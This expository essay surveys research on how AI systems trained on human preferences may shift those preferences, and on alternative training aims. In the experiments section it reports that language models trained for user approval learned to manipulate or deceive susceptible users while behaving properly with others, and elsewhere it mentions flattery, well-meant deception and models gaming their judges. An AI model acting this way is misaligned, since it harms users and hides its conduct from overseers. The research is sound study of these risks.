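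Suppose Nina is learning the violin. Each evening, her assistant can either leave her alone, and she practises, or suggest short videos, and she watches them. An evening of videos leaves her wanting more of them, and an evening of practice restores her enthusiasm for the violin. How she scores practising and watching videos depends on which of these moods she is in.

| Nina's state | An evening of practice | An evening of videos |
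|---|---|---|
| Keen on the violin | 5 | 1 |
| Keen on videos | 0 | 8 |

Nina's earlier preferences favour spending every evening on practice, and her later ones favour spending it on videos. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The table already contains everything there is to know about Nina's preferences, so more data wouldn't help, and someone has to decide which preferences should count.

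### Eight ways to decide which preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose. The table applies each to ten evenings, and Nina is keen on the violin at the start.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Best policy for Nina | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Nina's on each evening | Videos every evening (73 against 50) | Rewards making her easier to please |
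| Final reward | Nina's at the end | Videos every evening (80 against 50) | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Nina's at the start | Leave her alone | Can hold her to old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Nina's as it would have been without the assistant | Leave her alone | Can't improve on how she would have changed anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Nina's on each evening, but the assistant may not alter how her preferences develop | Leave her alone | Rules out welcome influence |
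| Myopic reward | Nina's on each evening, with no thought for later ones | Leave her alone | Misses delayed costs |
| Privileged reward | One version of Nina's that somebody picks as correct | Depends on the version | Somebody has to pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Nina's | Leave her alone | Often permits only inaction |

Under the real-time objective, the first evening of videos scores 1, but the next nine score 8 each. Influencing Nina scores higher once the assistant plans three evenings ahead, when videos total 17 and practice totals 15. Carroll and colleagues prove for a class of simple cases that if changing someone raises her average reward in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will change her. Under the final objective, one evening of videos is enough for influence to score higher, because Nina will then look back on that evening and give it an 8.

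Most of the other objectives protect Nina in this case but fail in others. If the developer had recorded her preferences while she was keen on videos, the initial objective would favour videos on every later evening, even after she had returned to the violin. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the current preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, although he might have come to question them himself. Retraining it later may not help if by then he sincerely asks for the same encouragement.

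A system scored by someone's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant could give him the push he needs, but once he is a poet he will hate it. Judged by his initial preferences, the assistant should push him and then keep him writing. The natural shifts objective gives the same result, because without the assistant he would have kept his ambition. The privileged objective does too, if somebody picks the ambition as his correct preference.

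A system that plans only one step ahead avoids slow campaigns of persuasion, but it can still influence people in ways that raise its score immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets more clicks at first but reduces people's trust in later recommendations. A system that plans one step ahead always chooses it, while one that plans further ahead would account for the lost trust. No planning horizon is safe in general, because a longer one lets the system account for such harms but also gives it more ways to influence people.

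The constrained objective and ParetoUD err towards caution. The constrained objective would stop a music teacher's assistant from giving a bored pupil a love of the violin, because she wouldn't have developed it on her own. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, allows a policy only if every version of the person finds it at least as good as having no system. From those policies, it selects ones that can't be made better for one version without being made worse for another. ParetoUD would permit teaching that every version of the pupil welcomes, but it permits nothing for Nina, since her violin-loving self objects to any evening of videos.

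Carroll and colleagues also match these objectives to existing methods, with some simplification. Recommender systems trained on clicks resemble the real-time objective, and learning a reward model and then optimising it over long interactions resembles the initial objective. Standard RLHF for language models is placed under both final and myopic reward. It is final because annotators judge an answer after reading it, so flattery or false confidence in the answer can affect their verdict. It is myopic because training usually covers one answer at a time. The incentive to change people over weeks should therefore be much weaker in standard RLHF than in training that rewards a system for a user's approval across many conversations.

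Carroll and colleagues built these tiny examples to show that each objective can fail, so they are little evidence of how often it would. They also point out that the same numbers can describe influence most people would welcome. If evenings on the sofa replace practice and running replaces videos, Nina dislikes her first run, enjoys the later ones, and is glad the assistant suggested it. The scores are identical in both cases, so the reward functions don't capture what makes one manipulation and the other encouragement.

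### Experiments on training for approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users in several everyday settings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who rewarded it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else, so a developer who checked average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation. Extra safety training and a second model that filtered out bad answers helped in some settings, but in others they led to subtler manipulation.

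The users were simulated, so these results show what such training can reward, but not how many real people would be susceptible or how much they would change. The chatbot that misled customers in Liang and colleagues' television shop is a related case, and the GPT-4o update suggests that approval signals may push a deployed model in a similar direction.

There is better evidence that language models can change real people's views. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated model shifted people's views on policy issues. It also cites Costello and colleagues, who found that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. Neither experiment involved training a model on the participants'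 approval, and the conspiracy study shows that a model's influence can be beneficial.

### Assistants in a changing society

Personal assistants' influence on individuals may add up if nearly everyone has one. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a mathematical model of this in July 2026. Its simulations usually follow 1,000 people, each with an assistant. The model represents each person's values as a point in a 60-dimensional space, and a second point represents the values that would best suit current conditions. The second point drifts slowly and sometimes jumps, as it might after a technological or ecological shock.

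At each step, four things move a person's values: small random changes, the average values of her neighbours, what she learns from current conditions, and her assistant. The assistant keeps a running average of her past values and pulls her towards it. Tomašev and colleagues call the strength of this pull "alignment strength", but they acknowledge that this usage is unusual and that the pull could also be described as a type of AI influence.

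For one person with no neighbours and steadily drifting conditions, they derive how far her values trail behind the best ones:

lag = speed of drift × (α + λ)/(λ × w).

Here α is the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its record of her values, and w is how quickly she learns from conditions. With the defaults α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, she trails by 40 steps' worth of change. She would trail by 20 without the assistant's pull and by 120 with a pull of 0.5. If the assistant updated five times as fast and the other defaults stayed the same, she would trail by 24.

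An assistant that never updates its record, like one trained once on old labels, does more damage. Under the default settings, the person's values would change only a third as fast as conditions, so they would fall further behind as long as conditions kept drifting.

A user would have little reason to stop using a slowly updating assistant, because in the model people's trust depends on how well the assistant matches their own values. At the default settings, the assistant stays so close to the user's values that she uses it more than 99% of the time, even though both lag behind changing conditions. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They also find that after a sudden shock, people whose assistants pull strongly on their values take much longer to recover, and in an extreme case they don't recover during the simulation.

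Social change may slow if institutions follow people's values. If institutions adjust to people as quickly as people learn from conditions, then by the paper's formula norms would move at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce, and the default assistants would reduce that to a third.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that assistants should influence a person less and update faster when her values no longer suit her conditions. In the simulations, this frees people from their old values. A real assistant would need a way to tell which values suit the conditions, information that is given in the simulations.

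The main finding follows closely from the assumptions that new conditions always call for new values and that assistants always pull people towards old ones. Under those assumptions, a stronger pull is bound to do harm. Tomašev and colleagues admit that real norms can also change for the worse, and that loyalty to older values might protect people when, for example, a society is eroding human rights. In their equations, that loyalty counts as a failure to adapt. In the model, every assistant also has the same settings, everyone has access to one, and there are no births or deaths.

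A simulation like this can show which quantities would matter if assistants pulled people towards their past values, but not whether real assistants do this, how strongly, or whether a given change in norms deserves to succeed. The researchers present it as a way to choose questions for richer simulations and for studies of real people.

### Governing how preferences change

If AI systems will influence people's preferences anyway, developers could try to regulate that influence. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose this as the main task of alignment. They start from the claim that people have several layers of preferences, from momentary wants through practical goals to identity and abstract values. They also claim that these layers change over time and that people form them partly through interaction, including with AI systems.

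Under the proposal, a system still tries to improve a person's well-being as best it can estimate it, but only in ways that respect five constraints:

- It shouldn't increase conflict between the layers, such as between Nina's wish to relax and her commitment to music.
- She should endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
- Her preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast compared with how they would develop under some baseline.
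- The system shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape her preferences.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Several of these would help Nina. An assistant that noticed the conflict between her momentary wants and her longer-term goal would have a reason to hold back the videos. A limit on influence would stop it from replacing one with the other in a single evening. The constraint on beliefs would have prevented the false claims in the television shop. The proposal also avoids ParetoUD's paralysis, because it permits some influence that an earlier or later self would reject.

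Looking back is a weak safeguard by itself. After ten evenings of videos, Nina would endorse every one of them, which is the same flaw as in the final objective. The protection must come mainly from the limit on influence, but Kanwal and Tran leave open how large that limit should be, what baseline to use, and how to measure a change in preferences. For a school, they suggest comparing the system with a human tutor. Elsewhere the baseline might be no intervention, but they concede that this fails where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, because a person may then need help to change.

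So someone must decide which changes are legitimate. Kanwal and Tran accept this and write that the problem has no determinate answer "without further normative commitments about which changes should count as improvements". They argue that developers already make such decisions when they design a system, and that writing them down as constraints lets others examine them. That is a reasonable argument for being explicit, but it doesn't settle who should decide. A company that profits when people keep watching has an interest in how much influence its own rules permit.

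Leaving the decision to the user helps only up to a point. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order a burger. Both instructions are hers, and the assistant can either follow the old one and override what she wants now, or follow the new one and make her earlier precaution worthless. Carroll and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that people manage to help friends in this position acceptably without a general theory.

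Kanwal and Tran would make the constraints stricter the more influence a system has. A tool that occasionally corrects spelling hardly needs them, but a companion that remembers years of someone's conversations would need all five.

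## What to collect and what to aim at instead

Developers could avoid some of the losses described so far by keeping fuller records of the same judgments. Other losses would remain even with perfect records, because in a case like Nina's someone must still decide which of her preferences should count. Researchers have therefore proposed new aims for training as well as better data.

### Dates, repeats and reasons

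The easiest improvement is to store a date and an anonymous annotator code with every label. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the date as an example of hidden context, because annotators' choices may depend on the month or the day of the week, and the reward model receives neither. Dates alone can show that old and new labels differ, but not why, because the annotators and prompts may also have changed.

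Repeated items help separate these causes. Ghafouri and colleagues propose showing annotators some items twice within a project, which would measure random error. To measure change, a developer would also have to bring some of the same people back months later. Suppose annotators repeat 80% of their choices within the hour and 75% after three months. With 1,000 independent repeats at each interval, the difference would be about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. At the prices Lambert gives, 2,000 extra comparisons would cost from about $2,000 to $20,000 or more, which is a small part of a $500,000 contract, though finding the same annotators again may be harder than paying them.

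Asking annotators to record their reasons could show whether they chose answer B for the nervous speaker because of its sympathy or its advice. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset includes a written justification with each comparison. But justifications take time to write, and they may be unreliable, since people in Wu's choice-blindness experiment readily explained choices they hadn't made.

It may be safer to ask about sympathy, accuracy and usefulness separately before asking for an overall choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each value and weighting the scores according to the context. A developer could then give accuracy more weight in a medical conversation than in a request for a poem. Somebody still has to choose the qualities and set the weights, and the data won't cover any quality left off the list.

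Developers can also use the strength of a preference. When Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2, it subtracted a margin m inside the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −ln[1/(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)))].

The margin was larger when annotators had called one answer much better, so the reward model had to score those two answers further apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the amount of data grew, which is a reason to doubt that recording preference strength will make a large reward model much more accurate. Recording strength could still help a developer decide which labels to recheck, since people in the three-day retest seemed to repeat their strong preferences more often than their weak ones.

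### Predicting a range of scores

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores that an answer might receive as the hidden context varies. In one version, each answer has an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(A over B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²)],

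where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If A's average is one point above B's and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that people will choose A 92% of the time. With standard deviations of 2, the figure is 64%. The other version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. Both versions learn from ordinary comparisons, so the developer needs no new labels.

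The method also measures how much hidden context matters. The measure is the variance of the answers' average scores divided by the total variance, which includes the spread of scores within each answer. A value of 1 means that the text of an answer accounts for all the variation. The first version gave 0.89 on Anthropic's helpfulness labels and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels. It gave only 0.53 on the two sets combined, even though the combined data didn't show whether an annotator had judged helpfulness or harmlessness. A developer could try the same test on labels from different years. If the value for 2024 and 2026 combined were well below the value for either year alone, the annotators' judgments would probably have shifted, though a change of workforce could produce the same result.

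To make the reward model more cautious about jailbreaks, Siththaranjan and colleagues then ranked answers by the 1st percentile of each answer's predicted range of scores instead of the average. This penalises an answer that some annotators would score very low.

| Reward model trained on both sets of labels | Scored the harmful response higher | Predicted which answer people found more helpful |
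|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and standard deviation, ranked by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and standard deviation, ranked cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, ranked cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range did not help by itself. The gain came from ranking cautiously, and it cost about two points of accuracy on helpfulness.

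Caution suits jailbreaks because the harmful answer is the one annotators disagree about. It would do damage in the college-admissions example, where mentioning the Pell Grant was worth 10 points to a fifth of users and −1 to the rest. Even if the reward model learned those values exactly, the bottom 1% point would be −1 for mentioning the grant and 0 for leaving it out. The cautious rule would drop the information, although mentioning it has the higher average. A developer can see from a wide range that people disagree about an answer, but somebody then has to find out why.

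### Giving recent labels more weight

If labels are dated, a developer can give older ones less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each label's contribution to the DPO loss by γ^k, where k is the label's age in time steps and γ is slightly below 1. When γ is 0.95, a label loses half its weight in about 14 steps.

Suppose a developer has an equal number of labels from each of 100 steps, and everyone switches from preferring A to preferring B after step 80. Then 80% of the labels favour A, so a model trained on them without weights ranks A above B. If each label's weight falls by 5% for every step of age (γ = 0.95), the labels for B carry about 65% of the total weight, enough to reverse the ranking. The other 35% still favours A, so the model learns a much weaker preference for B than people now have.

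Son and colleagues tested the method by simulating changes in preference. In one experiment, they labelled 10,000 pairs of answers, using one reward model before a chosen step and another after it. When the two models disagreed on nearly every pair and the switch came late, weighting improved accuracy on the new labels by up to 20 percentage points. When they disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, weighted and ordinary DPO performed about equally well. Another experiment gradually blended American survey answers into German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Accuracy was above 60% with weighting and around 55% without it, and simply adding the date to the prompt made little difference.

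These experiments show that the method can follow a change in preferences, but not that preferences change this much, because no real person changed her mind in them. On Chatbot Arena, voters' standards changed much more than their rankings of models, so weighting data by its age should help more with ratings of whether an answer is acceptable than with comparisons. Repeated votes on unchanged models could help a developer choose γ.

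In some experiments, Son and colleagues set γ with a formula that used the known date of the change. A real developer would have to estimate that date. Setting γ too low wastes good data. If preferences haven't changed, 100 steps of labels discounted with a γ of 0.95 are about as precise as 39 steps weighted equally, although accuracy held up in the researchers' own test without drift. A single γ also discounts old judgments about drug doses as fast as old judgments about slang.

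The method also treats people's present preferences as the correct ones, and the finished model then serves future users according to their past preferences. Son and colleagues relate this to two of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared. Training more often would keep the model closer to current preferences, but it wouldn't show that Nina's latest preferences are the right ones to follow.

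### The preferentist view

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "preferentist" for views that treat preferences as the basic material of alignment. They describe these views through four theses and offer an alternative to each. Most approaches to alignment assume at least two of the four.

| Preferentist thesis | Alternative |
|---|---|
| People act, approximately, to satisfy preferences that a utility function can represent | Model people as reasoning with limited time and attention, sometimes without a complete ranking |
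| Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI systems should be designed by that standard | Build systems whose preferences are consistent only within a limited task, or that can reason about which preferences are acceptable |
| A system is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences as far as possible | Align it with the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant |
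| A system is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences as far as possible | Align it with standards that the people affected negotiate and agree on |

The theoretical case for combining preferences comes largely from a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that everybody's preferences and the system's satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Under these assumptions, the system must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that real preferences may be incomplete, and that comparing one person's utility with another's needs a moral justification that the theorem doesn't provide.

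*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values to find out how common such assumptions are. Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 91% didn't say which people's values they meant. Some of this is unsurprising because the sample leans towards researchers who train on preferences. It includes only papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited at least one of four well-known works, one of which is the InstructGPT paper.

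Smart and colleagues also report that 53% of the papers treated values as static. That figure is weak evidence because their scheme counted a paper as static if it didn't explain how values change, and pairs of readers agreed on this question only 51% of the time. Their finding that researchers in the field rarely say what they mean by a value is more secure.

Smart and colleagues would like researchers to draw on anthropology and study values as part of a community's way of life. Researchers could then record reasons and customs that no preference comparison captures. But they would still have to choose whom to observe and how to describe them, and Smart and colleagues stress that communities change.

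### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that much RLHF already aims at something other than preferences. An annotator who judges which answer is more helpful or less harmful is applying the developer's standard, so "preference" is the wrong word for the label.

They propose making the standard explicit and fitting it to the system's job. As they describe it, a good assistant doesn't presume to know what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person decide without pretending that one option is clearly best. It puts her deeper values ahead of a momentary request, leaves her free to change those values, doesn't manipulate her, and considers other people. An assistant that met this standard would have told Tom that quoting his colleague's salary could harm the colleague, even though Tom preferred the more encouraging answer that evening.

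Everyone with a stake in an AI system would help set the standard it follows. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted stories. Most users might say they would enjoy it, so adding up their preferences would favor allowing it. A negotiated standard could instead give copyright holders a veto.

They expect agreement on standards to be easier than agreement on a ranking of every possible outcome. They suggest three ways forward if people can't agree. Developers could follow the norms that people would hypothetically agree to. Groups could run separate systems where doing so wouldn't burden others. Where a system could seriously harm others, the parties would have reason to negotiate at least a minimum level of safety.

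Actual agreement is also a partial and dated record. Some people won't have taken part, nobody will have foreseen every case, and later users won't have agreed to anything. Hypothetical agreement makes this worse, because a developer has to predict it from what people have said or done before. But negotiation has an advantage over collecting labels, because people can give their reasons, object to the result and ask to reopen it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want systems to adapt as norms change, but the institutions that would run such negotiations mostly don't exist yet.

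### Staying uncertain about preferences

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell keeps preferences as the aim. He proposes that machines should seek only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what those are, and treat people's behaviour as the ultimate source of evidence about them. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues had formalised this idea in 2016 as what researchers now call an assistance game. In this game, a person and a machine share one reward function, but only the person knows it, so the machine has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction. Standard RLHF instead fits a single reward model and then optimises against it.

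Suppose Tom's assistant has drafted an email for him and estimates a 60% chance that sending it would gain him 10 points and a 40% chance that it would lose him 20. Sending it without asking has an expected value of 6 − 8 = −2, and deleting it is worth 0. If the assistant shows Tom the draft and he approves it only when it would help him, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The assistant therefore does best by letting him decide. The same reasoning gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off.

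The result depends on Tom knowing whether the email is good or bad. If he always approves a good email but also approves a bad one with probability q, asking him is worth 6 − 8q. At q = 0.75, asking is worth no more than deleting the draft. Tom couldn't foresee his manager's reaction, and uncertainty about preferences doesn't give him that knowledge. It also doesn't remove the need for a theory of people's mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't provide.

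Assistance games deal well with missing information, because the machine has a reason to ask for more. In their basic form, they deal less well with outdated information, because they treat the person's reward function as unknown but fixed. Suppose an assistant has seen Nina choose videos on 800 of 1,000 evenings, and she then gives them up. If it counts every evening equally, it will still put her chance of choosing videos at 73% after 100 evenings without them. A designer can let the assumed preferences drift, or discount old evidence as Son and colleagues do, but must then decide how fast people change and whether to count changes the assistant caused.

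### What people would want on reflection

Idealised preferences are the preferences a person would have if she knew more and had thought more carefully. Philosophers have long used the idea to explain what is good for someone, since it excludes wishes based on mistakes. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, extended the idea to humanity and called it coherent extrapolated volition.

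Aiming at people's informed preferences would correct many errors in preference data. Tom wanted to send the email because he misjudged his manager, and a system with this aim would have advised him to wait. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a system might even infer what people would want after more reflection, if it had a good model of how they reason within their limits.

They call this only a partial solution, because some changes in what people value don't make anyone better informed. Someone who takes up an art or a new way of life may know all the relevant facts before and after, yet want different things afterward. Nina could likewise understand exactly what the violin and the videos offer and still rank them differently in each mood.

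No record exists of idealised preferences, the ones people would have after good reflection, because nobody has completed that reflection. A developer has to predict them from people's current statements and choices and from some view of what good reflection involves. Both belong to a particular time, and the prediction is very hard to check. A developer could try a modest version now by asking annotators what they would prefer if a particular belief of theirs turned out to be false.

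### Aligning to aspirations

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, call that kind of question a real improvement but don't think it goes far enough. Their main complaint about preferences is that even consistent and widely shared ones often harm the societies that hold them, not that the record is incomplete. They also worry that negotiation among people with harmful values would endorse those values, so they propose setting part of the content in advance.

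Kazeev and Phan frame the proposal as constrained optimisation. The system's objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem. The constraints are factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and the system can refuse if no answer satisfies all three. For example, an assistant could write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. Within these constraints, it should adapt to local conventions and to reasonable disagreements, such as those over how far people should rely on their families in old age.

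The case for making honesty a limit also applies to training on later outcomes. Exaggerating how well a treatment works may persuade a patient to keep taking it. If that improved the patient's health, a developer who rewarded only health would reward the lie, and hindsight simulation could do the same if the evaluator saw only the good result. Kazeev and Phan describe flattery and well-meant deception as mirror images, since a system trained on approval learns to please people and one trained on outcomes may learn to mislead them for their own good.

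The evidence that preferences themselves are at fault is more mixed. Kazeev and Phan cite a survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. That is a belief about how things work, and people who hold it may well resent the bribery. Kazeev and Phan also report that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, while only about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. A system that learned from what people say about physical punishment would therefore differ from one that learned from what they do. These figures support Kazeev and Phan's distinction between conduct and aspiration better than their claim that following preferences would mean endorsing violent discipline.

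Kazeev and Phan defend their minimum standards against the charge of cultural bias by pointing to outside benchmarks. They judge accuracy by the facts, competence by results, honesty by what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably. This works best for accuracy. Competence depends on which result counts, and they let the user's goal decide that, so the standard again depends on a preference. Laws differ between countries and change over time. Kazeev and Phan also accept that developers will have to compromise on how strictly to enforce the standards if anyone is to use the product.

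People still supply much of the content, and most of it reflects the time when they supplied it. Kazeev and Phan therefore ask developers to publish each version of the floor with the reasons for it, and to let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it.

### The principles developers publish

Some developers now write down how their models should behave. Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, directs Claude to consider a user's underlying goals, unstated standards and long-term well-being as well as her immediate request. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude if the user would endorse it on reflection, which is a test of idealised preferences.

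OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on who may give which instructions. In the December 2025 version, OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the businesses that build on its models, then the user's requests. Users can change many defaults, such as the tone of an answer. OpenAI also writes that the assistant exists to help users, not to flatter them or always agree with them. Under either document, an answer could therefore be wrong even if the user would have picked it.

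Anthropic writes that it will revise its constitution as its understanding improves, and that parts of it may come to look badly mistaken. OpenAI dates each version of the Model Spec and keeps earlier ones available, so outsiders can see what changed. Documents like these are easier to correct than preference labels. A reader can dispute a sentence about flattery and the company can rewrite it, but nobody can tell from thousands of old comparisons which ones expressed a view the company has since abandoned.

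Documents such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec still reflect the views of particular people at a particular time. Company staff write them and decide on revisions. Anthropic sought comments on its constitution from outside experts and earlier Claude models. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people around the world on model behaviour, compared their answers with the Model Spec and adopted some changes. Consultation brings in more people's views, but the company chooses the questions and may reject the answers.

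Revising a document also doesn't change a model by itself, because developers have to turn a principle such as "don't flatter" into training data. To do that, a person or another model has to judge whether a given answer flatters, and those judgments can be hasty, inconsistent or out of date. A model may also learn to satisfy its judge without answering better, as happened with the written criteria in Yang and colleagues' experiments. A user reading the latest version of the document can't assume that the model she is talking to learned from it.

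### The case for using preference data anyway

Lambert accepts much of the argument against preference data, and writes that modelling preferences accurately is "an impossible problem to ever completely solve". But he thinks the data is so rich that developers would struggle to replace it. The reason given in *The Nature of Preferences*, a summary of one of Lambert's chapters by his publisher, Manning, is that RLHF in practice deals with manageable problems of style and performance and doesn't try to settle the full complexity of human values.

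Lambert's argument starts from the fact that people can recognise a better answer much more easily than they can write one. A comparison is useful even when both answers are wrong, because the model can still learn from which one is clearer or less wrong. Instruction tuning, the usual alternative, trains a model to reproduce example answers piece by piece, while RLHF uses judgements of whole responses and also trains the model on what to avoid. Lambert reports that RLHF carries over to new kinds of request much better. After ChatGPT appeared, many researchers tried to get the same results with a limited amount of instruction tuning, but he says later work repeatedly found that they still needed RLHF or something close to it.

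The evidence partly supports him. Contractors who hadn't supplied InstructGPT's training labels also preferred its outputs, and the Chatbot Arena rankings stayed much the same through 2024. Someone who wants clearer explanations doesn't need a complete theory of her values to get them, and a reward model that predicts her choice only 70% of the time can still help produce those explanations.

The proposed replacements also rely on human judgment. Written principles need people, or models trained on people's writing and choices, to apply them. Researchers have studied assistance games mostly in small problems, and nobody can collect idealised preferences. A developer who stopped using comparisons today would probably rely on her staff's opinions or on an AI judge, and neither is a fuller record of what users want. A large set of recent comparisons from varied people has considerable advantages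 over those options.

This defence is strongest where a mistake soon becomes obvious and does little harm, as with an answer that is too long. It is weaker when a style, such as flattery or a confident tone, affects what people believe or do. OpenAI's April 2025 update did well in user trials, and further comparisons of the same kind would probably have favoured it again. To show that such a model is useful, a developer needs evidence from outside the comparisons, such as expert checks of its claims or reports from users who have acted on its advice.
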